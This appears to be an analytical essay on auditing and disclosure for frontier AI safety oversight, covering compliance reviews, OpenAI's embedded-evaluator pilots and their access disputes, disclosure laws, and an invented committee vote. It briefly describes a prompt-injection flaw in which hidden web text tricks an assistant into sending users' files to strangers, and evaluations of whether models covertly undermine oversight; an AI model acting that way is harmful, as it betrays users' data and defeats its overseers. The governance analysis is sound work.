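Suppose a committee makes 40 decisions in a year and its published reasons misdescribe four of them. An auditor who reads the full records of ten decisions, chosen at random, has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. Reading twenty raises the chance to about 95%. So an auditor can provide quite strong evidence without reading every record. But if the company picks the sample, it can leave out all four, and even an auditor who reads twenty records will find none of them.

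*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines one kind of audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such a review could establish whether a committee received the required test results before it voted, but not whether the framework is any good. A company can therefore pass by promising very little, so passing an independent review may sound much more reassuring than it should.

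They propose three levels of openness about the result:

| Approach | What the public learns | What key stakeholders learn privately |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | That a review took place | Nothing further |
| More ambitious | The overall result | A summary report |
| Comprehensive | A summary report | Detailed results |

The minimalist version is close to useless to outsiders, because a company that failed badly could still announce that it had been reviewed. Even the comprehensive version keeps the details private, so readers have to trust the auditor's summary.

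Like the work on ethics boards, this paper is an analysis of options, not an experiment, and its evidence comes from other industries. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, which resembles the discipline effect. Employees also sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. But staff may instead censor themselves, especially if they expect the company to learn what they said.

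The evidence that outside auditors pose a security risk is weaker than it looks. One cited study counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Those third parties include all kinds of suppliers, so the figure is a poor measure of how often auditors leak information. The theft of Capital One's customer data is also cited as a case of someone exploiting a weakness found during a compliance review, but the US Department of Justice described the hacker as a former Amazon employee who had scanned for badly configured accounts.

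Auditors can still leak. A company can reduce the risk by vetting auditors as it would new staff, recording which files they open, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders review their security this way, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse an audit.

An audit can also make an oversight body better informed. Homewood and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could receive a detailed audit report. Schuett and colleagues point out that part-time members of company boards depend on managers for information, a weakness that such a report would help with. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that internal audit, a team of staff who check the company's own procedures, could be an independent ally. Internal auditors know where to look and work there all year, but because the company employs them,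 they are better at informing a body than at convincing outsiders.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most ambitious plan. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand attempts by the company to deceive the auditor. These grades would help readers tell a brief check from a thorough investigation. The contributors include people from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all of which now audit OpenAI. These contributors know the work well, but they also have an interest in more audits being done.

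### The promise of employee-like access

An embedded auditor works inside the company for weeks or months instead of testing a nearly finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the monitors and procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo wants to do this kind of work, but its argument is sound, because testing a finished model can't show whether staff ignored an earlier warning.

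Anthropic was the first to promise independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access.

METR and Redwood Research had worked on an independent audit of OpenAI before Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent the company a letter on 9 September. The letter asked whether OpenAI had restricted their access to any information. An auditor with the right to list what it asked for and didn't get could answer that question in its own report, so a senator wouldn't have to ask the company.

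According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work on 22 September. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored their safety committee, because publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

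After OpenAI dismissed them in October, Korbak and colleagues urged the company to keep Altman's promise. They worried that it might use their firing to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, but the first four embedded assessors, announced on 16 November, were given much less access than an employee gets.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

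METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

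More is public about the terms for the other two. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
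| Subject | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Whether models could covertly undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Redactions | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the auditor can disclose about its limits | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something |

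The right to disclose refusals is the best part of these terms. It lets readers know that something is missing and how much it matters, even when a redaction hides the evidence for a conclusion. Without it, a report based on a tenth of the evidence could look the same as one based on all of it.

Two other terms are more worrying. Transluce gets access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these, so under these terms Transluce couldn't have published its findings about that model. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an employee says that a manager dismissed a warning, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo may be able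 to publish only that OpenAI declined.

Assessors also have a harder time talking to staff than a real employee would. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to each other. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

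The pilot could be a real improvement for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because it would provide evidence, including about internal models, that doesn't pass through OpenAI's managers. Transluce will give the committee the complete, unredacted findings and can take complaints to it directly. Outsiders will learn that the committee received the report, but not whether it acted on it.

Independence is a further problem, because auditors and AI companies draw on the same small group of people. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI has at least tried to address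 this by including rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods in its protocols.

### Who can end an auditor's access?

A company that dislikes an auditor's questions can end the access, narrow it, or not renew it. Transluce's published terms don't specify who may end the pilot early. Under those terms, OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This would probably let Transluce disclose an early end too, but an explicit right to do so would be safer.

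Non-renewal is a harder problem than cancellation because a six-week pilot expires without anyone having to cancel it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An auditor hoping to be invited back has a reason to write a gentle first report, even if nobody asks it to. Longer contracts would reduce this pressure, and so would a rule that only the SSC, not OpenAI's managers, can end a contract.

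Apollo's access was in dispute within three weeks. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would get selected models, training data, monitoring records and help from researchers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued.

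Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, perhaps because some access seemed better than none.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about what OpenAI offered, since the full agreement isn't public. But they know there is a dispute, and roughly what it is about, while there is still time to resolve it. They were worse off with the WilmerHale review, which ended in a one-page summary with no account of what investigators could see. Chen's complaint also shows the pressure on an auditor who speaks up, and OpenAI still decides how much Apollo will see.

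OpenAI's terms are better documented than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing to mean that it would go ahead with embedded evaluators even if it wouldn't slow down alone. In early November METR published an assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, and NPR reports that the assessment raised concern in the field about AI building more powerful AI. So outside assessors can publish findings that are uncomfortable for a company. The same questions about redactions, refusals and early endings apply to both companies.

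### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require some disclosure about safety, but none requires an oversight body to publish its discussions, votes or dissents.

| | Public | Officials only | About oversight bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework; a report on each new model with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The framework must describe internal governance |
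| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The framework must allocate responsibility for oversight, for instance to a board committee |

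The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta refused. The code gives officials much more information than it gives the public, which is appropriate for evidence that could help an attacker. For everything else, the public has to trust officials to read the reports carefully, just as it has to trust the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI.

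SB 53 sensibly lets a company remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but requires it to describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The company must keep the full version for five years.

The law can also indirectly enforce promises about a body. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will approve each major release, and then skips that approval, the state can fine it.

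But this gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about the committee in the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities. The company's broader Preparedness Framework covers more, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Legislators could close this gap by requiring each framework to name the bodies that review a release and to disclose whether they approved it.

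### A 4–1 vote to release a flawed model

An invented case shows how these methods could work together. A safety committee of five is deciding whether to release an AI assistant that can read users' files. Testers have found that hidden text on a web page can trick the assistant into sending those files to a stranger. Engineers expect to fix this in 30 days. Until then, they have a partial safeguard that stopped 490 of 500 test attacks.

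Managers want to release the model now. Four of the five members agree, provided file access stays off unless a user turns it on. They think the remaining risk is small and that users will benefit in the meantime. The fifth wants to wait. If attackers made 10,000 attempts before the fix, a 2% failure rate would mean about 200 thefts, and the fifth member expects real attackers to succeed more often than the testers did.

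| When | What the public learns | What people with confidential access learn |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | The committee approved the release 4–1, with conditions; file access is off by default and users shouldn't turn it on for confidential files; the fingerprint of the sealed record | The auditor and the regulator get the test results, the managers' proposal and both sides' reasons |
| After the fix | The weakness, the test results, the majority's reasons and the unnamed dissent | The auditor checks that the fix works |
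| After one year | The managers' original proposal, whether the company kept to the conditions, and any known thefts | The auditor compares the sealed record with everything the company published |
| Never | Attack steps that would still work on other products, names of staff who raised concerns, customers' data, individual remarks | Only those who need a particular detail for their work see it |

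The hardest choice is how much to disclose on the first day. Announcing that web pages can trick the assistant would tell attackers where to look, but if the company says nothing, users will take a risk they don't know about. A practical warning about confidential files lets users protect themselves and reveals much less, though a good attacker may still guess why the company wrote it. If the committee couldn't find a warning that was both useful and safe, that would be a strong argument for waiting the 30 days.

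The body can publish its vote count immediately. A count of 4–1 shows outsiders that at least one well-informed person objected, and it doesn't help anyone attack the model. The body has to wait to publish the dissenter's reasons, because they describe the model's weakness.

Software companies already stage their disclosures like this. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds in other people's software. Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, which makes sense when they have to fix it. In the committee's case, the company has to fix the flaw but also has an interest in hiding how risky the release was, so it shouldn't control the timetable alone.

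The committee should therefore set a deadline, say 90 days, when it votes. If the fix isn't ready by then, the company has to announce that a security condition is overdue, and the committee has to vote again on whether the model stays available. If attackers start using the weakness earlier, the company should warn users at once, because secrecy no longer protects them.

If the committee had instead voted 4–1 against the release and managers had gone ahead anyway, the company would owe the public a notice of the override when it released the model. The notice could give users a good reason to be careful without describing the weakness.

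After a year, the record can show whether the majority or the dissenter judged the risk better. If there were no thefts, the majority may have been right or lucky, and the auditor can help determine which by checking how many attacks the safeguard stopped. Members could then voluntarily disclose their votes. In a committee of five, though, four members doing so would reveal the fifth's vote, so the committee should agree before voting to publish either everyone's name or nobody's.
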